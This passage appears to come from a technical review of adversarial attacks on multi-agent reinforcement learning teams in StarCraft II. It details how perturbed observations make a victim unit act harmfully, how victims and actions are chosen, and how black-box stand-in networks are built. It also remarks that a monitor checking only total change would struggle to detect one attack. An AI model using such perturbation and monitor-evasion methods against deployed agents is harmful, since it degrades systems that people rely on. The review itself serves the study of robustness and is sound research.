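The rule is stricter than the attacker needs. The victim picks the action with the highest Q-value, so the attacker gains whenever the target action's Q-value rises faster than those of the other actions, even if they all rise. Suppose there are two other actions and they share the combined gradient equally. Raising feature $i$ alone by one unit lifts the target's Q-value by 0.5 and each of the others by 0.15, which narrows the gap by 0.35. Raising both features by one unit narrows it by 0.6 but takes twice the L1 norm, so the gap narrows by only 0.3 per unit of L1 norm. Raising feature $i$ alone is therefore slightly more efficient, even though the rule rejects it.

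This difficulty comes from applying the rule to raw Q-values. If the attacker first turned the Q-values into probabilities, as Huang and colleagues did for their Atari agents, any change that raised the target's probability would lower the combined probability of the other actions by the same amount, because probabilities add up to 1. Every feature that affects the target's probability would then pass the sign test. The original JSMA attack used the network's raw outputs, while Carlini and Wagner's version used probabilities, according to another survey with the same main title, *Adversarial Examples* (2017). Lin and colleagues don't compare the two, so it is unclear whether a version based on probabilities would have needed smaller perturbations. One drawback of probabilities is that an action far behind the leader has a probability close to zero and therefore a tiny gradient.

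Both features in a pair must move in the same direction, so the attacker can't raise one and lower the other in a single round. For example, one feature might have gradients of +0.2 for the target and −0.2 for the rest, and a second might have the opposite gradients. Raising the first or lowering the second would increase the target and decrease the rest, but the pair's gradients sum to zero on both counts, so the pair scores zero. The attacker would have to use each feature in a different pair.

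The small observation is an advantage here, although Lin and colleagues list it among the obstacles to an attack. With 96 features, there are 4,560 pairs to score in each round. With the 28,224 inputs of an Atari agent, there would be almost 400 million, and *Adversarial Examples* (2017) already describes JSMA as very slow on ordinary images. Lin and colleagues mention that an attacker could consider three or more features at once, though each extra feature increases the computation. Triples would mean scoring 142,880 combinations per round on 2s3z, which is still manageable.

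### Raising the step size until the action changes

The second modification concerns the step size $\theta$. Lin and colleagues found that no fixed $\theta$ worked well and that a large one did not always beat a small one. They hypothesize that the gradient changes quickly as the observation changes, so a gradient that holds for a change of 0.1 may point the wrong way after a change of 0.9.

The earlier Stalker example, with Q-values of 5.0 for shooting, 4.6 for stopping and 2.0 for walking away, shows the trade-off. If the pair of features above is available for any target action and the gradients stay constant, raising both features by $\theta$ closes the gap between the target's Q-value and the highest Q-value by $0.6\theta$.

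To make the Stalker stop, the attacker has to close a gap of 0.4. With $\theta = 0.1$ this takes seven rounds, which move each feature by 0.7 and give an L1 norm of 1.4. With $\theta = 0.9$ it takes one round, but the L1 norm is 1.8. The smaller step gives a smaller norm because it goes less far past the point where the action changes.

To make the Stalker walk away, the attacker has to close a Q-value gap of 3.0. With $\theta = 0.1$ this takes about 50 rounds, and the search may reach its round limit first. With $\theta = 0.9$ it takes six. Either way, the perturbation has an L1 norm of 10 or more and would push the same two features by 5 or more, far outside the range from −1 to 1. In a real network the gradients change after every round, so the search can switch to other pairs of features, but closing a wide gap still seems to require a large perturbation.

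A fixed $\theta$ with a maximum number of rounds therefore limits the total perturbation. Twenty rounds at $\theta = 0.1$ can produce a perturbation with an L1 norm of at most 4, and twenty rounds at 0.9 can reach 36. Lin and colleagues describe a larger $\theta$ as a larger budget in this sense. The dynamic version starts with a small $\theta$, which is enough for easy targets, and increases it only when necessary.

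### How many battles the team still won

Lin and colleagues played 100 games for each combination of step size and target rule. The table gives the percentage of games that the team still won.

| Attack on the observation | Step size | LW | OW | OWR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JSMA | 0.1 | 2% | 83% | 81% |
| JSMA | 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| JSMA | 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| d-JSMA | dynamic | 0% | 0% | 0% |

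At the smallest step size, the learned policies had little effect, and the team won more than four battles in five. The same policies had beaten the team every time when they controlled the Stalker directly. With LW at the same step size, the team won two battles in 100. At larger step sizes, the difference between LW and the learned policies disappeared, and the dynamic step reduced the team's wins to zero under all three target rules.

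So the fall to 0%, the paper's main result, doesn't depend on the learned policy. An attacker can get the same result with LW, which needs the victim's Q-values but no practice battles or second network. This fits the results for direct control, where LW reduced the team to five wins in 500 games. Zero wins in 100 games is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 3%, so the zeros in the table don't show whether the three rules differ in effectiveness.

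The methods differ more clearly in reward. The next table gives the best result Lin and colleagues report for each method, the average perturbation size, and the fall in reward when the same rule controlled the Stalker directly.

| Attack | Fall in reward | Average L1 norm | Fall under direct control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d-JSMA with OWR | 10.62 | 8.33 | 10.65 |
| d-JSMA with OW | 10.54 | 9.01 | 10.61 |
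| JSMA with OWR, step 0.9 | 10.43 | 9.80 | 10.65 |
| JSMA with OW, step 0.9 | 10.42 | 9.62 | 10.61 |
| JSMA with LW, step 0.9 | 9.78 | 6.34 | 9.48 |
| it-FGSM with LW | 8.36 | 20.37 | 9.48 |

The strongest attack, d-JSMA with OWR, cut the team's reward from 20.00 to 9.38 and was almost as effective as controlling the Stalker directly. In replays, the Stalker behaved much as it did when OWR controlled it. It occasionally took an action other than the one the attacker wanted, but the attack soon recovered because the policy picks a new target action at each step from wherever the Stalker has ended up.

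Lin and colleagues give only thin evidence for their conclusion that the penalty in OWR helps when the attacker works through the observation. With the dynamic step, OWR cut reward by 0.08 more than OW, or about four points of damage, and they report no error bars. If reward had a standard deviation of only 1 across lost battles, the average over 100 games would have a standard error of 0.1, more than the whole difference. They also seem to have trained only one policy per rule, and two OW policies trained from different random seeds might differ by more than 0.08.

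The penalty should reduce perturbation size, and the saving there is larger, 8.33 against 9.01. But with the fixed step of 0.9, OWR needed slightly larger perturbations than OW (9.80 against 9.62). At the step size of 0.1, where the penalty ought to matter most because the budget is tightest, OWR left 81 wins and OW left 83. Lin and colleagues also show that OWR's perturbations cluster more closely around zero than those of the other methods, which supports their view. The penalty may help a little, but these numbers don't establish that it does.

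The results for LW also raise doubt about the reasoning behind the penalty, which is that a target action is harder to induce when its Q-value is further below that of the victim's favourite action. LW always targets the action with the lowest Q-value, so its targets should be the hardest to induce. But LW was far more effective than the learned policies at the smallest step, and at the step of 0.9 it needed the smallest perturbation in the table, 6.34. Lin and colleagues don't explain this.

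One possibility is that LW soon moves the Stalker out of range of the enemy, where it has no valid shooting actions to outrank the target action and the Q-values of the remaining moves may be close together. This can't be the whole explanation, because OW also begins by walking away. Whatever the cause, the gap in Q-values is at best a rough guide to how much perturbation an action requires.

JSMA with LW did slightly more harm than LW under direct control (9.78 against 9.48). This is possible because LW isn't the best possible policy; an attack through the observation should not be able to outdo direct control by the best policy. The false observations also enter the Stalker's memory and change the later Q-values that LW uses to pick its next target, so the two versions don't follow identical plans. Chance and the choice of the best step size after the fact may each account for some of the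 difference. Whatever the cause, two versions of the same rule differed by 0.30, so a difference of 0.08 is too small to read much into.

### How small is an L1 norm of 8.33?

Lin and colleagues describe the attacker's goal as a minor modification to the observation, and support this with the average L1 norm of 8.33 over 96 features that range from −1 to 1. Spread evenly, that total would change each feature by 0.087, which would be small by most standards. Zhou and Liu later allowed up to 0.1 per feature in their test on SMAC, and *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks* (2023) used a perturbation magnitude of 0.05 on 2s3z.

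JSMA doesn't spread its changes evenly, however. Each round moves two features by $\theta$. At the largest step size that Lin and colleagues tested, each round adds 1.8 to the total, so reaching 8.33 takes four or five rounds. If each round picked a new pair, the attacker would change about nine features by 0.9 each and leave the other 87 alone. A limit of 0.1 on each feature would rule out this pattern but allow the even one. Lin and colleagues report only L1 norms, so we can't tell which pattern was more common. The dynamic version starts with small steps, so the actual changes probably fall somewhere between the two.

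A change of 0.9 in a health feature is drastic. A Stalker in the standard game has 80 points of health beneath its shield, so 0.9 of the maximum is 72 points. The change could make an unhurt Stalker appear to itself to have 8 points left, or make a nearly dead enemy appear almost intact. It could also turn a true value of 0.5 into 1.4 or −0.4, which are impossible because health ranges from 0 to 1. The update rule that Lin and colleagues publish has no step that keeps features within their valid range, though their code may include one.

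The position features behave similarly. SMAC divides distances by the sight range of nine, so a change of 0.9 shifts a unit's observed position by about eight, which is farther than a Stalker can shoot. The features must also be consistent with one another. By Pythagoras, an enemy at a relative position of 0.3 and 0.4 must have a distance of 0.5, so if the attacker raises only one coordinate, the distance no longer matches. Blocks for units out of sight contain only zeros. If the attacker raises just the health in such a block to 0.9, the observation describes an enemy at distance 0, which is possible in a real battle only if the enemy is on top of the Stalker.

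However, ordinary events in a battle change the observation by similar amounts. When a healthy enemy at the edge of the Stalker's sight steps out of view, its distance, health, shield and type flag all drop from 1 to 0, and its two coordinates change by a total of 1 to 1.4, giving an L1 norm of about 5. An attack with a norm of 8.33 is roughly as large as the change when one or two enemies disappear from view. A monitor that checked only the total change between steps would have trouble distinguishing the attack from normal play. Checking whether the values are consistent with one another would make the attack easier to detect.

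The average also hides how much the perturbations vary in size. Lin and colleagues plot the distribution, and for d-JSMA with OWR the density peaks close to zero, so at many steps the Stalker was already about to do what the attacker wanted or needed only a small change to its observation. Since the average is 8.33, other steps must have required much more. One of the plots extends to an L1 norm of 70, equivalent to a change of over 0.7 in each of the 96 features. The steps that need large perturbations may well be the important ones, such as the moment early in the battle when a healthy Stalker with enemies in range has to turn away, and the average is a poor guide to how conspicuous the attack would be then.

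### Flags, identity codes and the attacker's reach

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some SMAC features are discrete and say that they repeated the experiments changing only the continuous ones. They "did not notice a major performance difference", but they give no win rates, rewards or perturbation sizes for this version. On 2s3z, it would leave the attacker 47 features to change. If the total change stayed at 8.33, it would average 0.18 per feature instead of 0.087, but the restricted attack may have needed a larger or smaller total.

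The remark also matters because 16 of the 96 numbers, the previous action and the identity code, come from the agent's own software and don't describe the battlefield. An attacker who tampers with a sensor or a data feed could alter the other 80 but not these 16. The identity code is an especially tempting target because the shared network's behaviour for each unit depends on it. Increasing the entry for a Zealot's agent in the Stalker's input could make the network act as though the Stalker were a Zealot.

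Lin and colleagues don't report how often their search picked any of these 16 numbers. All 16 are flags, so the test on continuous features would have excluded them along with the other flags. If the attack really works about as well on the 47 measurements alone, it doesn't depend on access to the agent's internal bookkeeping.

### What this step requires

Besides having white-box access to the victim's network, the attacker has to read each true observation before the victim does, search for a perturbation, and substitute the altered observation in time for the victim's next action. The gradients also depend on the contents of the network's memory, so the attacker has to track those contents, for example by running a copy of the network on the same altered observations.

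This step takes little computation. In each round, the attacker runs one backward pass through a small network for each action, at most eleven in total, and then does simple arithmetic on the 4,560 pairs. LW requires nothing more, while OW and OWR also require the practice battles of step one.

Lin and colleagues did not test either of their two suggestions for an attacker without the network's parameters. To estimate gradients from queries, the attacker changes one feature slightly, queries the network and records how the Q-values change. At two queries per feature, one round takes 192 queries, so five rounds would take 960 for a single decision. The attacker would also have to reset the network's memory before each query and see its Q-values, but a deployed unit shows only the action it takes.

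The other suggestion is to attack a replica of the victim. Lin and colleagues cite Behzadan and Munir, who did this against a single agent trained with deep Q-learning, using both FGSM and JSMA to generate the perturbations. In principle, a replica could be built from recordings of the Stalker's observations and actions. It would need to match the original network more closely than an untargeted attack requires, because each perturbation has to produce one particular action in the original, and the attack has to keep working throughout a battle while the two networks' memories may drift apart.

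## A 2023 test with a tighter limit and a changing victim

The 2020 attack put no limit on how far a single feature could move, and it misled the same Stalker for the whole battle. Zhou and Liu's method, RTCA (robustness testing on the states of critical agents), moves no feature by more than 0.1 and chooses its victims again at every step. Like the earlier attack, it chooses a harmful action and then alters an observation to produce it, but it finds that action by search instead of using a trained adversarial policy. When RTCA attacked one agent at a time, a QMIX team on 2s3z still won 52% of its battles.

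Zhou and Liu describe RTCA as the first such test in which the victims vary, but that claim is doubtful. In 2022, *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* had already proposed choosing the most vulnerable agents with a learned function that weights each agent based on the current state, so the chosen agents can also change during a battle.

### Choosing a victim and an action

To compare victims, the attacker needs to estimate how the battle will go if, say, a Zealot retreats now. $Q_{tot}$ is a doubtful guide because it assumes good play after every mistake, and a deployed team normally doesn't include the mixing network anyway. Zhou and Liu therefore train a new network, $\tilde{Q}$, on battles that the finished team plays. It takes the full state $s$ and the actions $\mathbf{a}$ of all the agents, and training reduces

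$$\left(r + \gamma\, \tilde{Q}(s', \mathbf{a}') - \tilde{Q}(s, \mathbf{a})\right)^2.$$

This method is called Sarsa, after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. $\mathbf{a}'$ stands for the actions that the team really took at the next step, where QMIX would use the best combination available. Suppose the best combination at the next step is worth 10, but the agents, who see only part of the battle, choose one worth 8. QMIX would move its estimate towards the reward plus the discounted 10, and Sarsa towards the reward plus the discounted 8. The agents sometimes take random actions in these battles, so the network also learns what follows a mistake. (Zhou and Liu print the loss without the square, but then training could lower it forever by raising every estimate, so this is almost certainly a slip.)

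Sarsa fixes only part of the problem with $Q_{tot}$. The team in the training battles makes occasional random mistakes, but no attacker steers it, so the Sarsa value of a harmful action is still estimated as if normal play follows. The adversarial policies of 2020 did not have this weakness.

The attacker uses this value function to look for the victims and actions that give the lowest $\tilde{Q}$, while the other agents' actions stay the same. Zhou and Liu search with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves them by combining them. Each candidate lists the victims and the action each should take.

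1. Generate 400 random candidates and score each with $\tilde{Q}$.
2. For each candidate, pick three others at random and add half the difference between the second and third to the first.
3. Swap some of the resulting numbers with those of the existing candidate.
4. Keep whichever of the two has the lower $\tilde{Q}$, and repeat for a set number of rounds.

For example, with one victim on 2s3z, the three candidates might be agent 1 with action 4, agent 5 with action 10, and agent 3 with action 2. The new agent number is 1 + 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 2, and the new action number is 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 8. These numbers are only labels, so action 8 isn't meaningfully between the others. The arithmetic makes sense for quantities such as the position of a pixel, and Zhou and Liu took their settings from an attack that changes one pixel of an image.

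With one or two victims, the attacker hardly needs such a search, because it could score every combination. For one victim on 2s3z, there are at most 55 pairs of agent and action, and the initial population is already seven times that number. Two victims give 1,210 combinations on 2s3z and 5,488 on 3s5z, which has eight agents with 14 actions each. The search becomes useful with many victims, since misleading all eight agents on 3s5z gives about 1.5 billion combinations.

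Zhou and Liu's own test of population size fits this. With one victim on 3s5z, the QMIX team won 39% of battles when the attack used a population of 10, 32% with 400 and 29% with 1,000, a difference of about three battles. The running time rose from 31 to 170 seconds.

### One gradient step of at most 0.1

Once the search has named a victim and a target action, the attacker alters that agent's observation with a targeted version of FGSM. A single gradient step raises the log-probability of the target action and lowers that of the action the agent would normally take:

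$$\hat{o} = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(o + \alpha \operatorname{sign} \nabla_o\left[\log \pi(\hat{a} \mid o) - \log \pi(z \mid o)\right]\right).$$

Here $o$ is the true observation, $\hat{a}$ the target action, $z$ the agent's normal action, $\pi$ its action probabilities and $\alpha$ the step size. The clip function sets any out-of-range feature to the nearest valid value. The step as Zhou and Liu print it increases a loss that they want to minimise, so anyone reimplementing the attack has to reverse the sign.

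QMIX agents produce Q-values, and Zhou and Liu don't say how they turn these into probabilities. If they use the usual softmax, the bracket reduces to the target's Q-value minus the normal action's Q-value, up to a constant factor. Using this difference avoids a difficulty that Lin and colleagues met in 2020, when many features pushed all the actions up or down together. A feature that raises both Q-values equally doesn't change the difference, and the attacker moves each remaining feature in the direction that narrows the gap. A third action may still end up with a higher Q-value than the target.

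The cap limits which actions the attacker can produce. If each of the 96 features changes the gap by 0.2 per unit on average, moving all of them by 0.1 closes a gap of about 1.9. In the earlier example, the attacker could then make the Stalker stop, which requires closing a gap of 0.4, but couldn't make it walk away, which requires closing a gap of 3.0. The search doesn't account for this, so it may choose a target action that no permitted change can produce, and Zhou and Liu don't report how often the victims took the target action. The cap also doesn't force the total change below the 2020 average, since moving all 96 features by 0.1 gives an L1 norm of 9.6.

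RTCA requires more access than the 2020 attack. At every step the attacker must know the full state of the battle, predict what the other agents are about to do, and be able to alter the observation of whichever unit the search selects. The attacker also needs the victim's parameters to compute the gradient. An engineer testing a team has all of this, which suits Zhou and Liu's purpose, but an intruder who has broken into a single unit would not.

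### QMIX teams with one victim and with two

Zhou and Liu trained teams for two million steps on the maps 8m, 2s3z, 3s5z and 3s6z. They trained some with QMIX and others with value decomposition networks (VDN), a simpler method that adds up the agents' Q-values instead of passing them through a mixing network. They played 32 battles for each combination of team, attack and number of victims.

They compared RTCA with five other attacks, all under the same cap:

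- Random noise adds random values to the victim's observation.
- Untargeted FGSM takes a single gradient step.
- PGD repeats that step 20 times.
- ATLA trains an adversary to write the false observations directly.
- PAAD trains one component to recommend harmful actions and another to produce observations that cause them.

For these five, the victims were chosen at random at each step. The table gives the percentage of battles that the QMIX team still won. In each cell, the number before the slash is for one victim and the number after it is for two.

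| Attack on the QMIX team | 8m | 2s3z | 3s5z | 3s6z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97 | 97 | 90 | 90 |
| Random noise | 100 / 90 | 100 / 94 | 94 / 94 | 90 / 90 |
| FGSM | 90 / 42 | 65 / 13 | 65 / 13 | 61 / 6 |
| PGD | 87 / 52 | 65 / 13 | 61 / 19 | 55 / 10 |
| ATLA | 97 / 100 | 97 / 93 | 84 / 81 | 94 / 74 |
| PAAD | 77 / 52 | 87 / 10 | 65 / 10 | 48 / 16 |
| RTCA | 84 / 29 | 52 / 10 | 32 / 0 | 35 / 6 |

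Random noise had almost no effect. Zhou and Liu conclude that some noise even helps the agents, but on 2s3z the rise from 97% to 100% is a single battle. When Lin and colleagues made a Stalker take random actions, its team lost nearly every battle, but adding noise of up to 0.1 to observations presumably doesn't change what most units do.

A second victim made a large difference on every map. On 2s3z, RTCA reduced the team's wins by about 14 with the first victim and by 13 more with the second. On 8m, it reduced them by only about four with the first and by 17 more with the second. Eight identical Marines may have enough spare firepower to make up for one that wastes its shots, but not for two. The pattern on 8m also appears with FGSM, so it doesn't depend on how RTCA chooses its victims.

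With one victim, the 2s3z team also lost less badly than it did in 2020. Its average reward was 16.93. If it scored about 20 in each battle it won, it averaged about 13.7 in those it lost, compared with 9.38 under the strongest attack by Lin and colleagues. The difference is about 220 points of damage, enough to kill one and a half Zealots. Changing the victim at every step may explain part of this. The fixed Stalker of 2020 could walk away and stay hidden, but a unit that RTCA misleads for one step may see the battlefield correctly at the next and return to the fight.

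### How much 32 battles can show

If a team's true win rate is 50%, the standard error over 32 battles is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 32}$, or 8.8 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is therefore about 17 points either way. RTCA's 52% on 2s3z is compatible with anything from about 35% to 69%. When two attacks both leave a team winning about half its battles, their results must differ by about 25 points, or eight battles, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Near 0% or 100% a smaller difference is enough. (Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/31, so 31 battles probably counted in each cell, which hardly changes these margins.)

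By this standard, RTCA clearly damages QMIX teams on 2s3z, 3s5z and 3s6z even with one victim. The damage isn't clear on 8m, because the difference between 84% and 97% is four battles. Adding a second victim clearly does harm on all four maps.

The ranking of the attacks is less certain. With one victim on 3s5z, the QMIX teams won 32% of battles against RTCA and 61% to 65% against FGSM, PGD and PAAD, a difference too large to be luck. On 3s6z RTCA's advantage over FGSM is borderline, and on 2s3z the gap between 52% and 65% is four battles. Pooling the four maps gives a better test. With one victim, the teams won about 63 of 124 battles against RTCA, 83 against PGD, 86 against PAAD and 87 against FGSM. That gap is also too large to be luck, so RTCA is probably the strongest of these attacks when it can mislead only one unit. With two victims, the teams won 14 battles against RTCA and 23 against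 FGSM, a difference that chance could produce.

PAAD did better than RTCA with one victim on 8m, where the QMIX team won 77% of battles under PAAD and 84% under RTCA. Zhou and Liu explain that the eight Marines do the same job, so a randomly chosen victim will often be a critical one. That is plausible, but the difference is only two battles.

The comparison also favours RTCA in two ways. Zhou and Liu trained ATLA and PAAD with every agent as a victim but tested them with only one or two. RTCA chooses both the victim and the target action, while FGSM attacks a random victim with no target action. No test varies these two choices separately, so the results don't show which matters more.

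A later run on 3s5z suggests that RTCA owes much of its advantage with one victim to choosing the right unit. With four, six or eight victims, the team won no battles under either RTCA or PAAD, so only reward separates them. With all eight agents as victims, there is no unit to choose, and PAAD did more harm. It cut the QMIX team's reward to 8.26, against 9.13 for RTCA, and the VDN team's to 4.86, against 6.02. These gaps are several times their standard errors, but they may also reflect that PAAD had trained for exactly this situation and that RTCA's search faced far more combinations.

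### VDN teams and the value function

VDN teams were generally easier to defeat. The second table has the same format but omits 3s6z, where Zhou and Liu considered the VDN team too weak to test.

| Attack on the VDN team | 8m | 2s3z | 3s5z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 90 | 84 |
| Random noise | 100 / 94 | 94 / 90 | 74 / 87 |
| FGSM | 68 / 16 | 45 / 3 | 42 / 3 |
| PGD | 74 / 19 | 45 / 6 | 23 / 0 |
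| ATLA | 97 / 90 | 94 / 87 | 77 / 81 |
| PAAD | 87 / 23 | 48 / 3 | 52 / 3 |
| RTCA | 68 / 6 | 52 / 6 | 6 / 0 |

Under FGSM and PGD, the VDN team won less often than the QMIX team on every map and with either number of victims. Under RTCA with one victim on 3s5z, the VDN team won 6% of its battles and the QMIX team won 32%. Part of the difference may come from the VDN teams being weaker on 2s3z and 3s5z even before the attacks. Zhou and Liu report no repeated training runs, so the results could reflect these particular teams as much as the two training methods.

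On 2s3z, RTCA did slightly less harm to the VDN team than FGSM, PGD or PAAD. Zhou and Liu attribute this to the team's poor play there, which would have given $\tilde{Q}$ poor data to learn from. But the team won 90% of its unattacked battles on 2s3z and only 84% on 3s5z, where RTCA did best. With one victim, the gap between 52% and 45% is also only two battles, so it may be due to chance.

The VDN results matter more for the argument about $Q_{tot}$. Zhou and Liu reran RTCA with each team's own value function in place of $\tilde{Q}$.

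| Team and map | Own value function, % won | Sarsa value function, % won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QMIX, 8m | 74 / 35 | 84 / 29 |
| QMIX, 2s3z | 52 / 10 | 52 / 10 |
| QMIX, 3s5z | 48 / 3 | 32 / 0 |
| QMIX, 3s6z | 39 / 0 | 35 / 6 |
| VDN, 8m | 84 / 16 | 68 / 6 |
| VDN, 2s3z | 87 / 39 | 52 / 6 |
| VDN, 3s5z | 42 / 0 | 6 / 0 |

For QMIX, using the Sarsa function instead of $Q_{tot}$ made no detectable difference in 32 battles, and on 2s3z the win rates were identical. Zhou and Liu conclude that QMIX's value function is accurate enough to guide the attack. So although the objection to $Q_{tot}$ is sound in theory, relying on $Q_{tot}$ did little to weaken this attack. That is less surprising because both functions assume normal play after the current step. For VDN, the Sarsa function was clearly better with one victim on 2s3z and 3s5z. VDN can only add up the agents' separate values, which may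 be too crude to show which unit matters most at a given moment.

Zhou and Liu also tried attacking each kind of team with a value function learned from the other kind's battles. With two victims on 3s5z, the QMIX team won 3% of its battles when the function came from VDN battles, compared with 0% when it came from QMIX battles. On 8m with one victim, the VDN team won only 29% of its battles when the function came from QMIX battles, compared with 68% when it came from VDN battles. They see this as promising for black-box attacks. Using another team's function would remove the need for practice battles with the target team, but the gradient step in their attack still used the victim's own network.

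### A neighbouring test

Zhou and Liu cite the 2020 attack as related work but did not include it among their baselines, so their result is not a replication. The closest baseline is PAAD, which also chooses a harmful action first and then creates an observation to produce it. The difference between 52% and 0% on 2s3z doesn't measure the effect of the tighter limit alone, because the victim, the source of the target action, the gradient method and the team also differ.

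Both studies tested untargeted FGSM, which allows a rough comparison. Under this attack on 2s3z, the QMIX team won 28.7% of battles in 2020 and 65% in 2023. The gap is larger than the 2023 figure's margin of about 17 points, so the 2023 conditions were probably easier on the team. The comparison can't separate the effect of the smaller changes to observations from that of the randomly changing victim.

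The figures above come from Zhou and Liu's ECAI 2023 paper. It gives the same win rates for RTCA as their June 2023 preprint, and adds PGD, the population-size test, the runs with four or more victims and a link to the code. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed the method further in a journal article, *Adversarial Attacks on Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models in Continuous Action Space*. They kept the changing victims, differential evolution and Sarsa, and added gradient information to the search. The article deals with continuous actions, such as how hard to steer, whereas SMAC's are discrete. It tests three environments, two of them related to industry, and reports stronger attacks than existing methods, but it doesn't update the StarCraft results.

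Chen and colleagues later tested two attacks on the same QMIX teams: the 2020 attack and one they credit to Zhou's 2024 work, which also finds its victims by differential evolution. The teams won fewer battles under the newer attack on all four StarCraft maps. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues turned to defence, training StarCraft II teams alongside an adversary that perturbs their observations.

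## Later re-runs of the 2020 attack

Three later studies used a version of Lin and colleagues' attack as a baseline for their own attacks. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* adapted it to simulated robots in 2022, Chen and colleagues ran it on four larger StarCraft maps in 2025, and *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* ran it on 2s3z, the original map, in February 2026. None ran the strongest version from 2020, in which OWR chose the target action and d-JSMA altered the observation.

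| Study | Task | Team's training | Victim | Choice of target action | Change to the observation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues, strongest version | 2s3z | QMIX | one Stalker | OWR policy | d-JSMA |
| *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* | simulated robots and particles | MADDPG | one or more agents | trained adversarial policy | FGSM in several steps |
| Chen and colleagues | four StarCraft maps, football, particles | QMIX | one default agent | a harmful action, rule not specified | method not specified |
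| *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* | 2s3z | QMIX | one Stalker | lowest Q-value (LW), going by the baseline's name | FGSM, going by the baseline's name |

Researchers usually spend less effort tuning a baseline than their own method, so a poor result for the 2020 attack in these studies is weaker evidence about how effective the attack is than a good result would be.

### Four larger maps with a fixed victim

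Chen and colleagues (AAAI 2026) trained QMIX teams on 1c3s5z, 8m, bane_vs_bane and 27m_vs_30m. On 1c3s5z, each side has a Colossus (a large walking machine), three Stalkers and five Zealots. On bane_vs_bane, each side has 20 Zerglings and four Banelings, which explode on contact. The teams are strong, and the one on 27m_vs_30m won 94% of its unattacked battles, compared with the 49% that Samvelyan and colleagues published for QMIX in 2019.

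Their version of the 2020 attack misleads the same default unit at every step of the battle. They describe the original as based on JSMA, but don't specify the re-run's step size, its rule for choosing the harmful action, or which unit is the default. On 1c3s5z that unit could be the Colossus, a Stalker or a Zealot, and misleading some of these would presumably hurt the team more than misleading others.

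The table gives the percentage of battles the team won, then its average reward. The last column is for AMI, a separate attack in which the attacker directly controls a default unit's actions.

| Map | Units on the team | No attack | 2020 attack | Direct control (AMI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 100% / 20 | 25% / 13.68 | 17% / 12.27 |
| 8m | 8 | 100% / 20 | 32% / 14.56 | 25% / 13.30 |
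| bane_vs_bane | 24 | 100% / 20 | 43% / 16.02 | 36% / 15.52 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 94% / 19.24 | 47% / 16.78 | 39% / 15.68 |

The attack still did serious damage, but no team collapsed as the 2s3z team had in 2020. The defeats were also narrower. Assuming the 1c3s5z team scored about 20 in each battle it won, it averaged about 11.6 in its losses, compared with 9.38 under the strongest attack on 2s3z.

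The AMI column makes it less likely that the 2020 attack was weak because its perturbations often failed to make the victim take the harmful action. Under AMI, the attacker controls the unit directly, so it always does what the attacker wants, yet the teams' win rates were only seven or eight percentage points lower than under the 2020 attack. Perfect perturbations might therefore have helped the attacker very little, at least with a fixed victim and an adversarial policy of AMI's quality.

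AMI's policy may not have been very harmful, though. Guo and colleagues' traitor, one Marine among eleven, cut a QMIX team to two wins in 32 battles. A well-trained hostile Marine on 8m should be able to do at least as much damage, since it is a larger share of the team, yet under AMI the team won a quarter of its battles. Either Chen and colleagues' team coped better with a bad member or neither fixed-victim attack found the most harmful behaviour.

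Chen and colleagues also measured the size of the perturbations in the L-infinity norm. For the 2020 attack they report 0.19 on 1c3s5z, 0.15 on 8m, 0.22 on bane_vs_bane and 0.23 on 27m_vs_30m. A change of 0.19 in a Stalker's health feature is about 15 health points. The largest step size used in 2020, 0.9, corresponds to 72 points.

These figures suggest much smaller perturbations than in the attack that reached 0%, but if they are averages over all the steps of a battle, they could hide a few very large changes. In the 2020 attack, many steps needed almost no perturbation. If four steps in five needed none and the fifth needed a change of 0.9, the average would be 0.18. The formula that Chen and colleagues print also takes the largest signed difference instead of the largest absolute difference. Read literally, it would ignore every feature that the attacker lowered, though this is probably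 a mistake in the formula.

The same attack was also run outside StarCraft, on two short football drills and two tasks in which particles have to reach landmarks. In the football drills, the attacked teams' win rates fell from 100% to 6% and 21%. The particle tasks have no winner, but the reward fell from −547 to −968 on one and from −9.7 to −35.1 on the other.

### AdapAM: choosing the victim at every step

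Chen and colleagues built their own attack, AdapAM, for an attacker who can't read the team's networks. It works as follows.

1. The attacker records what the team's agents observe and do, and trains a stand-in network to imitate each agent.
2. In practice battles, a selection policy reads the full state at every step and picks a victim and a harmful action for it.
3. The attacker uses the victim's stand-in to compute a perturbation that should produce that action.
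4. The real victim receives the altered observation and acts on it. The selection policy then receives the team's reward with the sign reversed and learns from it.
5. In the attack itself, the selection policy no longer learns, and the attacker repeats the second and third steps throughout the battle.

The stand-ins are trained with generative adversarial imitation learning. Each agent has two networks, an imitator that plays the game in its place and a discriminator that is trained to classify observation-action pairs as coming from the real agent or the imitator. The imitator improves by producing pairs that the discriminator classifies as real.

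The stand-in gives the attacker a network whose gradients are available, but it may be an imperfect copy. Chen and colleagues define a stand-in as a mapping from the current observation to an action, while a QMIX agent also uses its memory of earlier steps. The real Stalker can therefore take different actions after identical observations, but a stand-in without memory would have to choose the same action each time.

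On 27m_vs_30m each Marine has 36 possible actions, so choosing a unit and its action together would mean ranking 972 pairs. The selection policy picks the unit first, which leaves 27 options followed by 36. The training method is soft actor-critic, in which a critic network estimates the value of each choice and moves its estimate towards

$$y = -r + \gamma\left[\bar{Q}(s', i', \tilde{a}') + \alpha \log \frac{1}{\pi(i', \tilde{a}' \mid s')}\right].$$

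Here $r$ is the team's reward, $i$ the victim, $\tilde{a}$ the harmful action, $\bar{Q}$ a slowly updated copy of the critic, and $\pi$ the selection policy. Primes again mark the next step. The logarithm adds a bonus, weighted by $\alpha$, for unpredictable choices, which keeps the policy from settling too early on one unit. As with the adversarial policies of 2020, the critic's estimates account for continued harm by the attacker, because the next victim and action come from the attacker's own policy.

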